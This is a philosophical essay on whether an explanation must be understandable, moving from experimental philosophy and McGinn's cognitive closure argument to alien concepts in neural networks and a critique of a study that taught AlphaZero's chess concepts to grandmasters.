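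These results go further than the team's earlier hypothesis, which required only that an explanation be able to make someone understand. A theory can have that ability before anyone reads it, just as a liquid can be a solvent of salt before anyone adds salt. But if the participants are right, a correct and readable theory lying unread in a drawer becomes an explanation only when someone reads and understands it. Few defenders of the epistemic account would want to say this, because they usually ask only that a representation *could* give someone understanding.

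Waskan and colleagues checked whether participants in the first experiment had followed the stories. When the story said that scientists could understand the model but had not yet done so, only 58 per cent answered that it was simple enough for the scientists to understand, and 27 per cent that it was too complex. Some of the low ratings may therefore have come from people who doubted that anyone would ever understand the model. Lombrozo's review suggests that results for the model not yet understood might move closer to those for the understood one if participants were certain that it contained something to find.

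### A chairman, a vice-president and some Gizmos

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, raise a more basic problem. Dr Brown comes to understand the bursts by detecting large-scale patterns in the simulations, whereas no patterns have been found in the case where nobody yet understands the bursts. Participants might therefore think that a model explains only if it contains such patterns, and treat the scientist's understanding as evidence that it does. If so, they hold an objective view of explanation, much like the view that the record of the startled woman's nerves would explain her spilled tea only if it contained a short description of the reflex.

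To get round this, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used everyday scenes in which the words of the supposed explanation stayed the same. They borrowed a method from research on how people judge intentions. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that when a businessman pursuing profit knowingly harms the environment, people say he did it intentionally, but when he knowingly helps it, they say he did not. Later researchers found a similar asymmetry in judgements about what someone knows. One theory is that breaking a rule reveals more about a person's mind than keeping it. If judgements about whether someone has offered an explanation show the same asymmetry, that suggests they also depend on what people think is going on in somebody's mind.

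In the first experiment, 209 participants considered a story in which a vice-president tells a company chairman that a new programme will raise profits. The programme will also increase carbon emissions in some versions and turn the firm's products black in others, and this result either breaks or complies with an industry rule. Participants rated the chairman's understanding of both what would happen and why higher when the programme broke the rule.

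In the second experiment, 292 new participants also judged whether the vice-president had offered the chairman an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.80 when the programme broke the rule and 5.46 when it did not, a small but statistically significant difference. Breaking the rule had no significant effect on how likely people thought it was that an unreliable audio recorder had captured the conversation, so it did not simply raise every answer. A follow-up with more than 1,200 participants found a similar effect when the question was whether the vice-president's words "amounted to" an explanation.

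In the third experiment, with 382 participants, the story stated outright whether each man understood why the programme would harm the environment. The vice-president's description of the programme was the same throughout. The average rating for whether the vice-president had offered an explanation was 5.70 when both men understood, 4.78 when only he did, 3.93 when only the chairman did, and 3.08 when neither did. Breaking the rule no longer made a significant difference overall. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo had predicted this result if rule-breaking affected the ratings by changing participants' judgements about understanding.

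The text showed no differences between the descriptions, so it is hard to explain a gap of more than two and a half points that way. Participants could still have imagined differences. The story says only that the vice-president gave "a brief description of the mechanism" and summarises it, so people might suppose that a man who understands his subject put things better than one who does not. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo consider the possibility that understanding is merely evidence that someone offered an explanation. Their main reply is a statistical analysis of the second experiment, in which rule-breaking seemed to affect judgements of explanation through judgements of understanding, and not the other way round. But the same people gave both ratings at about the same time, so it is difficult to establish which judgement influenced the other. The reverse route also fell only just short of significance.

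Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo were also surprised that the speaker's understanding affected the ratings more than the listener's. Suppose a receptionist reads the mechanic's job sheet over the telephone without understanding it, and the car's owner then understands exactly why the battery went flat. According to Wilkenfeld's own theory, explanations are whatever brings about understanding, so the owner's understanding should matter more. But the participants' answers suggest that many would hesitate to say the receptionist had offered an explanation.

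The experiment concerns offering an explanation to someone, and Hempel and Craver never denied that this involves minds. Waskan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether one person had explained something to another, because the dispute is over whether a text or model *is* an explanation. The "amounted to" question comes closer to that dispute, but it still concerns one man talking to another. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe much of their work as a conceptual replication, which tests the same general idea by different means. Their work supports a link between explanation and understanding in ordinary speech. Neither they nor Waskan and colleagues included an account that only an enhanced or alien mind could follow, so the evidence on that question still comes from Braverman and colleagues' small groups.

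### Whether usage settles anything

The experiments damage the argument that an incomprehensible simulation is *obviously* an explanation because competent speakers would call it one. That argument relies on a prediction about what people say, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* describes the movement's general advice as being to check such assumptions against the world where possible. The public and the scientists were, at best, divided on this one. Craver's arguments about Snell's law and birth control pills don't depend on how many people agree with them, so the experiments don't affect them.

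Something that people would not call an explanation may still be one. People used to call whales fish, and they were wrong. Braverman and colleagues think that studying the minds of speakers would reveal much about explanation itself, provided that speakers have correctly picked out a real kind of thing, but the ratings cannot show that they have.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo offer three reasons for taking usage seriously anyway. First, philosophers should start by assuming that the everyday and technical notions are continuous, because it would be neater if they were. Second, someone who tries to clarify a concept without looking at how people use it may end up clarifying a different concept. Third, if ordinary judgements are biased, philosophers should know about the bias, because they probably share it. The second reason is the strongest, but it only applies to someone who wants to know what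 people already mean. A funding body deciding what neuroscience should produce can reasonably choose a stricter or looser notion than the public's.

Trout gave reasons to distrust the feeling of understanding, and Lombrozo's review cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made novices, but not experts, worse at spotting circular explanations. If people readily confuse how an account makes them feel with how well it explains, the same confusion may make them reluctant to accept an ungraspable account. But their reluctance may instead be a sound judgement about what explanations are for, and we can't tell which it is from low ratings alone.

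It is also impossible to tell from a rating alone which sense of "explanation" a participant had in mind. A participant who rates the simulation −1 may mean only that nobody has yet explained the bursts to anyone, which Craver could accept. To find a real disagreement, experimenters would have to ask separately about the causes, the description of them, and the act of explaining them to someone.

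Another method is to study how scientists use the word in their own work. Lombrozo's review describes a study by Overton of 781 articles in the journal *Science*. More than 45 per cent of them used "explain" or a closely related word, often with a qualification such as "could explain". In a sample of 25 uses, whatever did the explaining was always at least as general as what it explained. For example, a feature of a model might explain a feature of some kind of thing, but never the reverse. The sample is tiny, but it comes from scientists trying to explain something rather than from people paid to answer a questionnaire.

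*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) makes a broader criticism of experiments that ask what falls under a concept. Researchers who study disinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and the concept of a virus helps them even though no false rumour is a virus. Asking them whether a rumour counts as a virus would not show how the concept helps their work. The article recommends giving people different concepts and measuring how they perform on a task. In the case of the spilled tea, two groups of neuroscientists could be given the same simulation of the startled woman. One group would be told that it explains the jerk of her arm, and the other that it is an accurate record that nobody has yet explained. If only the second group went on to look for the reflex, neuroscientists would have a practical reason to keep the word "explanation" for something they can follow, however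 the public uses the word.

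## McGinn's claim that humans cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness

When the car backfired, the woman with the tea jerked her arm and felt a fright. The full record of what her nerves did would be too long for anyone to follow, but neuroscientists could write it in terms they already have. McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans cannot grasp the explanation of conscious states such as her fright, even if it is quite simple, because it refers to a property of the brain that no human can form a concept of. If he is right, humans cannot grasp at least one explanation, whatever help they have.

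### Introspection, the senses and the missing property

McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. A mind can also recognise a problem without being able to formulate the solution. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has seen, heard or felt, as David Hume thought human minds do. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it warms, and could wonder why, but it would never arrive at the idea of a molecule, which the explanation requires.

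McGinn begins by arguing that consciousness has an explanation. Brain states cause conscious states, and he finds it implausible that they do so as a brute fact or by a miracle. Before anyone had a natural account of how life developed from lifeless matter, it was reasonable to expect one, and he thinks the same is true of consciousness. He concludes that the brain must have some natural property, P, that makes it conscious, and that there must be some theory, T, that describes P and explains how experience depends on the brain.

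One way to look for P is introspection, or attending to one's own experience. The woman can learn what it is like to be frightened by attending to her fright. However closely she attends, she will not discover how the fright depends on her brain, because introspection gives her the experience without its link to the brain. Thinking about the concept of fright won't help either, just as thinking about the concept of life would not have told biologists how living things came from chemicals.

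McGinn also argues that humans could not understand a general theory of how brains produce experience, even if we could somehow explain our own case. Such a theory would have to cover bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. To understand that part of the theory, we would need a concept of what this is like for the bat. McGinn agrees with the philosopher Thomas Nagel that we cannot form one, just as someone blind from birth cannot conceive of what it is like to see red.

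The other way to look for P is to examine the brain. Our senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, and McGinn thinks no such property could make it intelligible that a brain feels anything. He invites readers to try to imagine one that could. Scientists can also posit things they cannot observe, but he argues that they form concepts of these by extending what they do observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Extending what we observe in the brain would only give us more things of the same spatial kind. He thinks a looser method, in which scientists posit whatever best explains their observations, would fail too. What they observe in a brain is physical, and physical causes are enough to explain it, so they would never need to posit consciousness, and therefore would never need to posit P.

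McGinn concludes that P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, exists but that humans cannot grasp it. He suspects that T, the theory describing P, is less complicated than some theories we do understand, since consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution, long before language. The obstacle, in his view, is "not the size of the problem but its type". Our descendants could have much larger brains and still not understand T if they formed concepts the way we do. He still held this view in 2000, when, according to Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, he called the bond between mind and brain an "ultimate mystery".

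One weakness in the argument is that McGinn considers introspection and perception separately, while researchers use them together. An experimenter might record the activity in a volunteer's brain and ask what the volunteer is feeling. The experimenter then has to explain the pattern that connects the recordings with the feelings, so experience is already part of the data. McGinn could reply that P is in neither source, so it cannot be in both together, but two sources can reveal something that neither does alone. For example, a surveyor can use two photographs taken at known positions to work out how far away a tree is, even if neither photograph shows the distance by itself.

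McGinn also concedes that our mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection. He uses this to imagine a very different mind, perhaps God's, that forms all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones and might find the mind-body problem easy. But humans already combine mathematical concepts with observation. Physicists, for example, describe electrons using abstract mathematical spaces that nobody arrived at by imagining smaller versions of visible things. McGinn's argument makes it credible that humans are closed to P, but he still needs a reason to think that no such combination could ever lead to P, and his comparison of molecules with small objects doesn't supply one.

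### Reasons to expect limits somewhere

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out a more general reason, from Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), to think that some explanations are beyond us. Some people's minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds, and they will never understand certain truths because they cannot acquire the concepts. There could be beings whose minds are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a nine-year-old's. Nobody thinks that the world contains only what a nine-year-old can conceive of, so it would be odd to think that it contains only what we can.

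Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, argued that the built-in constraints that guide learning must put some concepts beyond us. Any finite set of examples fits a great many rules. A child who hears the word "dog" a few times could in principle take it to mean dogs and foxes, or dogs seen before Tuesday, but children guess better than that, so their minds must have some structure that favours certain concepts. McGinn, who cites Fodor, similarly says that the human mind must work on some principles, and that nobody is entitled to assume that those principles allow us to solve every problem we can pose.

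One reply is that people acquire many concepts by relying on others. Someone who knows almost no physics can wonder how heavy a quark is, because physicists have settled what the word refers to. By this standard we already have a concept of P, since we can call it "whatever property of the brain makes it conscious". That lets us ask questions about P but not use it to understand anything. McGinn's claim must be about the fuller grasp that such understanding requires. A curious person can gain that grasp of quarks by studying with physicists, but if McGinn is right, no human could teach us about P.

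These arguments make it likely that some things are beyond human understanding, but they don't establish that consciousness is one of them. Nagel, whose example of the nine-year-old is useful to McGinn, later described his own position on the mind and the brain as fairly close to McGinn's, "but without his pessimism".

### An explanation that only God understands

Fodor believed that human minds have limits, but he doubted that it made sense to talk of explanations beyond them. In his London Review of Books piece *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's essays, he wrote that our only substantive notion of explanation is explanation for us. He asked how consciousness having no explanation differs from its having one that only God can understand.

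Monkeys see lightning but presumably cannot form the concept of electric charge. Lightning would look the same to them whether it had no explanation or had one they could not grasp. We know it has an explanation because we have found it. So there can be a real difference between having no explanation and having one that some creatures cannot grasp, even if those creatures could never detect the difference.

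McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it and absolutely closed if none could. He leaves open which kind of problem consciousness is, but says he would not be surprised if it were absolutely closed. On the ontic account, the brain property P would explain consciousness in either case, because P makes the brain conscious. On the epistemic account, an explanation must be able to give someone understanding. T, the theory that describes P, could do that for some other kind of mind if the problem is only relatively closed. If the problem is absolutely closed, T could not give anyone understanding, so consciousness would have a cause but no explanation.

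In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) raises a more radical doubt about whether we can make sense of concepts that are completely foreign to us. He treats having a set of concepts as having a language, and asks what it would mean for a language to be one we could not translate at all. If visitors from another planet made noises that nobody could interpret, Davidson thinks any evidence that we could not translate the noises would also be evidence that they were not speech. But he says this needs an argument, because simply assuming it makes translation the test of what counts as a language. A visitor from Saturn, whose language we could translate, might tell us that the noises were speech and offer to interpret, but this would not help, because we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

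Davidson starts from the usual claim that sets of concepts organise the world or fit our experience. To organise a wardrobe is to arrange the clothes in it. Likewise, a language can organise the world only if it picks out the things in it, and then it has a good deal in common with ours. To say that a theory fits all possible experience is just to say that it is true. So a completely foreign set of concepts would be one whose sentences were "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of this idea, because we do not understand truth independently of translation. He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to state, for every sentence, when that sentence is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German, and if we can't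 translate the visitors' sentences, we have nothing to put in that place.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who imagines a mind whose concepts are all foreign to ours, but McGinn does not need such a mind. Davidson allows that we can make sense of local failures of translation when we can translate most of the rest. A being that understood T could agree with us about tea, car exhausts and nerve cells, and we might fail to translate only what it said about P. Davidson warns that in such cases there is no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. That makes it hard to be sure that the being has a concept we lack, but does not show that the being has no such concept.

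Nagel accused Davidson of making what exists depend on what we can think. Edward defends Davidson with the example of a child who knows how to play chess and watches one player resign because the other could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never understand such an explanation for a position this complicated. Yet the child has the concepts of a king, a move and checkmate, and the explanation needs no others. Similarly, our language might be able to express every truth, as Davidson holds, even if we could never understand some of them. The example also matters for McGinn's claim, because it shows that someone can fail to understand an explanation, even after patient teaching, without lacking a concept.

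### Theories that never feel right

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of limit. We are representationally closed to something if we could never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if we could never grasp it intuitively. In Vlerick and Boudry's example, a physicist can use the equations of quantum mechanics to predict accurately how an electron will behave, yet find it impossible to imagine how a particle could be in two places at once. A true theory may never make intuitive sense to anyone, even though a false one can.

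Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing the two. He needs to show that humans could never produce T, but in their view he shows only that we are bewildered and cannot picture what an answer would be like. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who complained in 1991 that someone setting limits to our powers should at least look at the concepts that new research has made available. He also thought that well-chosen thought experiments could extend our intuitions. Intuitions do change, and the idea that the earth moves, or that creatures too small to see can kill people, once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now.

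The accusation is fair to one step of McGinn's argument, where he asks readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery. Our failure to imagine one is weak evidence about what science might produce. But he also gives reasons for thinking that we could never form the concept of P, which Vlerick and Boudry largely do not address. McGinn also considers whether we might already have the right theory and merely lack the feeling that it makes sense. He rejects this because he thinks we would stop being puzzled if God gave us P "on a plate". Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

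They also use "psychological understanding" for two things, and a person can have one without the other. Sometimes they mean a feeling that a theory makes sense, and sometimes they mean correctly grasping the theory, as a historian might grasp Ptolemy's theory of the planets without believing it. Physicists may lack the feeling about quantum mechanics, but they have a great deal of the skill that de Regt and Dieks called intelligibility. They know without calculating, for instance, that confining an electron to a narrower space will push its possible energies further apart. Because physicists have this skill, quantum mechanics shows only that people can do without the feeling.

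Suppose a machine gave neuroscientists an equation that predicted exactly what anyone was feeling, including the woman's fright, from the state of that person's brain. The neuroscientists don't know what most of its terms stand for, and like the people with the brain simulation, they can get answers only by running it. They would have something like a true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry think understanding something takes a connected web of accurate ideas about it, so they might not say that the neuroscientists understood consciousness. Someone who agreed with McGinn would say that the neuroscientists had a symbol for P but still lacked the concept.

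### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could, and that our only limits are memory and time, which paper and computers can extend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this idea as an analogy with universal computation.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other such machine step by step, given a description of it on the tape and enough tape and time. An ordinary computer would be universal too if it had unlimited memory. Such a computer could run any program that any other computer can run, however advanced, whereas a pocket calculator can perform only the operations on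 its keys. As far as anyone knows, no machine can compute anything that a universal machine cannot.

If human minds are like universal machines, the comparison with monkeys is much weaker. Monkeys might be like calculators and humans like computers. The fact that we understand things monkeys cannot would then be no reason to expect other beings to understand things we cannot. The analogy also partly answers Fodor, because a universal machine has a very definite structure that does not limit which programs it can run.

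But Turing's proof concerns carrying out steps. With patience, enough paper and the rules of chess, Edward's child could verify the checkmate by writing down every legal reply to every move, then every reply to those, until all the lines ended in mate. The child would then know that checkmate was certain, but might have no idea why, or whether it would still be certain if one pawn stood a square further back. To find out about the pawn, the child would have to repeat the whole exercise. The engineer who could vouch for every line of the car's record was in the same position.

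If understanding is a computation, a person with enough paper could work through every step that a superior mind goes through when it understands T. But that person need not understand T, just as someone can copy out a proof in a language they cannot read. Being able to follow the steps also would not refute McGinn's claim that we could never come up with T. A universal machine can run any program it receives, but Turing's result does not imply that it can write the program for itself.

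Deutsch's view therefore needs its own argument, separate from any about computing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a theory on which some intelligences can understand any other intelligence of the same "explanatory complexity class", but they leave open what such a class is and how to prove that humans belong to it. McGinn has an apparent counterexample. A person blind from birth can reason as well as anyone, but extra memory and time will not give them the concept of what red looks like. Deutsch's defenders could say that the person is missing an experience, not an explanation, since a blind physicist can understand everything about light and the eye. That answer works for optics but is less convincing for consciousness, because a theory of consciousness has to explain the experience itself.

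### Alien concepts in neural networks

McGinn's argument does not apply to neural networks, because it depends on how introspection presents the mind and how perception presents the brain. Researchers can read and change every number inside a network, and they want to explain its behaviour, which they can observe. Nagel's and Fodor's reasons do apply, since a network might form concepts that a human mind is not built to form.

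Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the question in terms of two sets of concepts, those a human understands (C<sub>H</sub>) and those a machine understands (C<sub>M</sub>). If C<sub>M</sub> lies entirely within C<sub>H</sub>, people can understand all the machine's concepts immediately. Any of the machine's concepts that lie outside C<sub>H</sub> and that people could never learn are alien concepts (C<sub>A</sub>). Ayonrinde and Jaburi are concerned with the alien concepts that affect what the machine does.

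They also describe alien concepts as ones that we cannot translate into human terms, but translation is a poor test of whether we can grasp a concept. Children learn what red is from red things, without translating the word into anything they already know. A machine's concept might have no equivalent in any human language and still be easy to learn from examples. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts from a machine.

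Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. According to its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose explanatory knowledge falls within some explanatory complexity class. According to its weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids, so either could be true even if a network might be too large for anyone to understand unaided. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for either form, and think interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak form.

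The conjecture is hard to assess until somebody defines the complexity class. If the class contains only those intelligences that humans can understand, the strong form is true by definition and gives no information about any actual network. The word "most" in the weak form is also a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by how much of the variation in a network's behaviour people can account for. But a network might behave in a familiar way almost all the time and rely on an alien concept only in rare emergencies. People could then account for nearly all the variation without understanding what the network did in those emergencies, when its behaviour mattered most.

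A network can also be hard to understand without having any alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle is about the general methods that networks learn, and they note that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb instead. A network with a million small rules, each in familiar terms, would resemble the brain simulation more than McGinn's P.

### What would count as evidence

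Suppose a network predicts heart failure from heartbeat recordings, and one pattern of activity inside it seems important, but cardiologists cannot say what it tracks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for such a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property, for example by copying the pattern into a case where the property is absent. Researchers can test whether the network uses the pattern by removing it and checking whether the predictions get worse. But they cannot fully check the other two conditions without knowing which property to look for. This is Davidson's problem on a small scale, since the less we can interpret the pattern, the less reason we have to call it a concept.

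The researchers could still gather indirect evidence. If networks trained separately on different patients developed the same pattern, it would be less likely to be an accident of one network's training. They could also show a second network examples of heartbeats that do and do not produce the pattern, and test it on new ones. If it could tell them apart, the heartbeats would contain something learnable. If cardiologists then studied the same examples with good teaching and plenty of time, and still did no better than chance, the pattern might be an alien concept.

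It might also be like the checkmate that the child could not follow because there was too much to keep track of, although the concepts were familiar. The researchers could test this by dividing the pattern into parts and giving the cardiologists notes and software to combine them. If the cardiologists could explain each part and how the parts worked together, the difficulty would have been the pattern's size. If they got the right answers merely by following the software's instructions, they would have shown only that they could carry out the steps. If they could predict the pattern reliably and say how it would change if the heartbeat were different, but complained that it never felt natural, they would be in much the same position as physicists with quantum mechanics.

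An explanation may still be too large for actual people to grasp, and Deutsch, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, sets this limit aside only by allowing more time and better tools. People may also lack an intuitive understanding of an explanation, but Vlerick and Boudry give good reason to think they can have a true theory without one. The hardest difficulty to judge is that humans may lack the necessary concepts. Davidson gives a reason to reject the possibility of a mind whose concepts are all foreign to us, but not of a mind with a few concepts we lack. Nagel and Fodor make it plausible that such concepts exist but do not identify any. McGinn identifies a candidate but does not rule out every way of reaching it. If Deutsch were right that humans are universal explainers, humans could acquire any concept an explanation required.

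Failed lessons could never prove that a concept was alien, because a better teacher might succeed. Stronger evidence would have to come from knowing how people learn, the kind of knowledge that lets us explain why someone blind from birth lacks the concept of what red looks like. But one cardiologist who learned to recognise the pattern in new patients, and could say what would make it appear or disappear, would show that this concept was not alien. That would be little evidence about the network's other concepts, particularly if the researchers had chosen this one because it looked easy to teach.

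## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the test of teachability

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of lesson as in the imaginary heartbeat example, but with a real network and real experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not seem to have, then tried to teach them to four of the strongest players in the world.

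The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns that emerged inside the program as it trained.

Other work suggests that chess networks also use concepts unfamiliar to humans. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, the first stages of its calculation. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which they say contain "alien representations". Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50 per cent,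 so the result shows that familiar concepts become hard to detect, which is weak evidence that unfamiliar ones have replaced them.

### Finding a direction without knowing what it means

The values in one layer of a network at any moment are a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in this space, and that the further a chess position's point lies along that direction, the more of the concept the position contains. They accept that AlphaZero may store some concepts in a more complicated form, which this method would not find.

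To find directions, they used the way AlphaZero looks ahead. Before moving, the program explores a tree of possible moves and replies and estimates how good each resulting position is. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and compared it with an inferior line from the same tree. Then they searched for a direction v along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step t

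Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the list after t moves of the inferior one. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The comparison has to hold by some margin, or a list of zeros would satisfy it. Many directions may meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most entries to zero and so to remove whatever is irrelevant to the comparison. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

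The researchers could find a direction without first saying what it meant, but they did steer the search towards advanced ideas. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves, so that the difference between them reflected something the program had learned late in its training.

After finding a direction, the researchers looked for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher along it than an inferior line did. They turned each position into a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

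### The first pupil was a network

Many directions found this way are uninteresting because they apply to only one position or match an idea players already have. The researchers therefore filtered them, first for teachability and then for novelty.

The pupil at this stage was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, Schut and colleagues wanted a pupil that had learned chess but not the concept, so they used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then trained the pupil to match the finished program's choices on some of the puzzles and tested it on the others. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, pupils reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

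To check whether a stronger player's moves would improve a weaker player whatever positions they came from, the researchers taught other pupils with positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games. These pupils improved much less. However, pupils who had studied a concept's puzzles did better than them even on random positions. The puzzles seem to be good teaching material in general, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the concept they are meant to share.

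To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions needed to represent each set. AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 in one late layer and the human games 7,857. In another layer, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters.

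The novelty filter compares games, and players' games are an imperfect record of what they know. A grandmaster might know an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Passing the filter makes it more likely that only the machine had a concept, but doesn't prove that no human did.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four players are in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players and have held a world title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They were not told which puzzles shared a concept. In the first round they tried to solve the puzzles. In the second they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, so this round was not scored. In the third they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles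 between the first and third rounds at random.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

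After the lesson, the players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the improvement about seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable but far from overwhelming evidence that scores rose.

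It is less clear why they rose. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but they consider this less likely because such strong players routinely look for surprising moves. Yet Grandmaster 1 had found none of AlphaZero's moves in twelve attempts. After seeing twelve surprising solutions, anyone would have good reason to distrust the natural move in the thirteenth puzzle, whatever concept it illustrated. Practice with such puzzles may also have helped.

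A comparison group could have separated these possibilities. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with networks but not with people. Each grandmaster also had a different set of concepts, so no concept was tried on two people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

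*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved by breaking with traditional strategies after seeing unconventional ones from the program AlphaGo. The study covers far more than four players, but it doesn't isolate any one concept that the players learned.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned something about the individual positions, at least. They described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade,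 and comes out better. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

A good player can follow that explanation, including the part about what would have happened otherwise, but it is much harder to say what this position shares with the others in its group. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but concede that it may not be clear what makes the examples a distinct concept. The grandmaster who studied it went from none correct out of four to two. If this player did learn the concept, they gained a feel for which plan would work, much like the skill that de Regt and Dieks call intelligibility, but no explanation that anyone could write down.

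### Why an alien concept could never pass

Suppose that a better study removed all these doubts, and that every grandmaster learned every concept. It would still not tell us whether AlphaZero has concepts that humans cannot learn. The objection runs as follows:

1. A concept passes the test only if some human learns it.
2. A concept that some human has learned is a concept that a human holds.
3. So every concept that passes is a human concept from then on.
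4. An alien concept is one that no human could learn.
5. So no alien concept can ever pass the test.

The argument is valid, and its premises are little more than definitions. As in the imaginary lesson for cardiologists, passing the test still shows that one concept is *not* alien, but is little evidence about the rest of what a machine knows. The first version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) described AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "not beyond human grasp". That may be true of the concepts the grandmasters learned, but those concepts had already passed a filter for teachability, and the test could not have identified any knowledge beyond human grasp, however much there was.

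Could a failed lesson do so instead? The answer depends partly on whether a machine pupil has managed to learn the same concept.

| Machine pupil | Human pupil | What the outcome means |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Learns | The concept is not alien. It was machine-only before the lesson if no human already held it. |
| Learns | Does not learn | The examples contain something that a network can learn. Humans may be unable to learn it, or these humans may have needed a better teacher, better examples or more time. |
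| Does not learn | Learns | The concept is not alien. The network was a poor pupil, or its training was unsuitable. |
| Does not learn | Does not learn | There may be no concept. The examples or the teaching may also have been bad, or both pupils unsuitable. |

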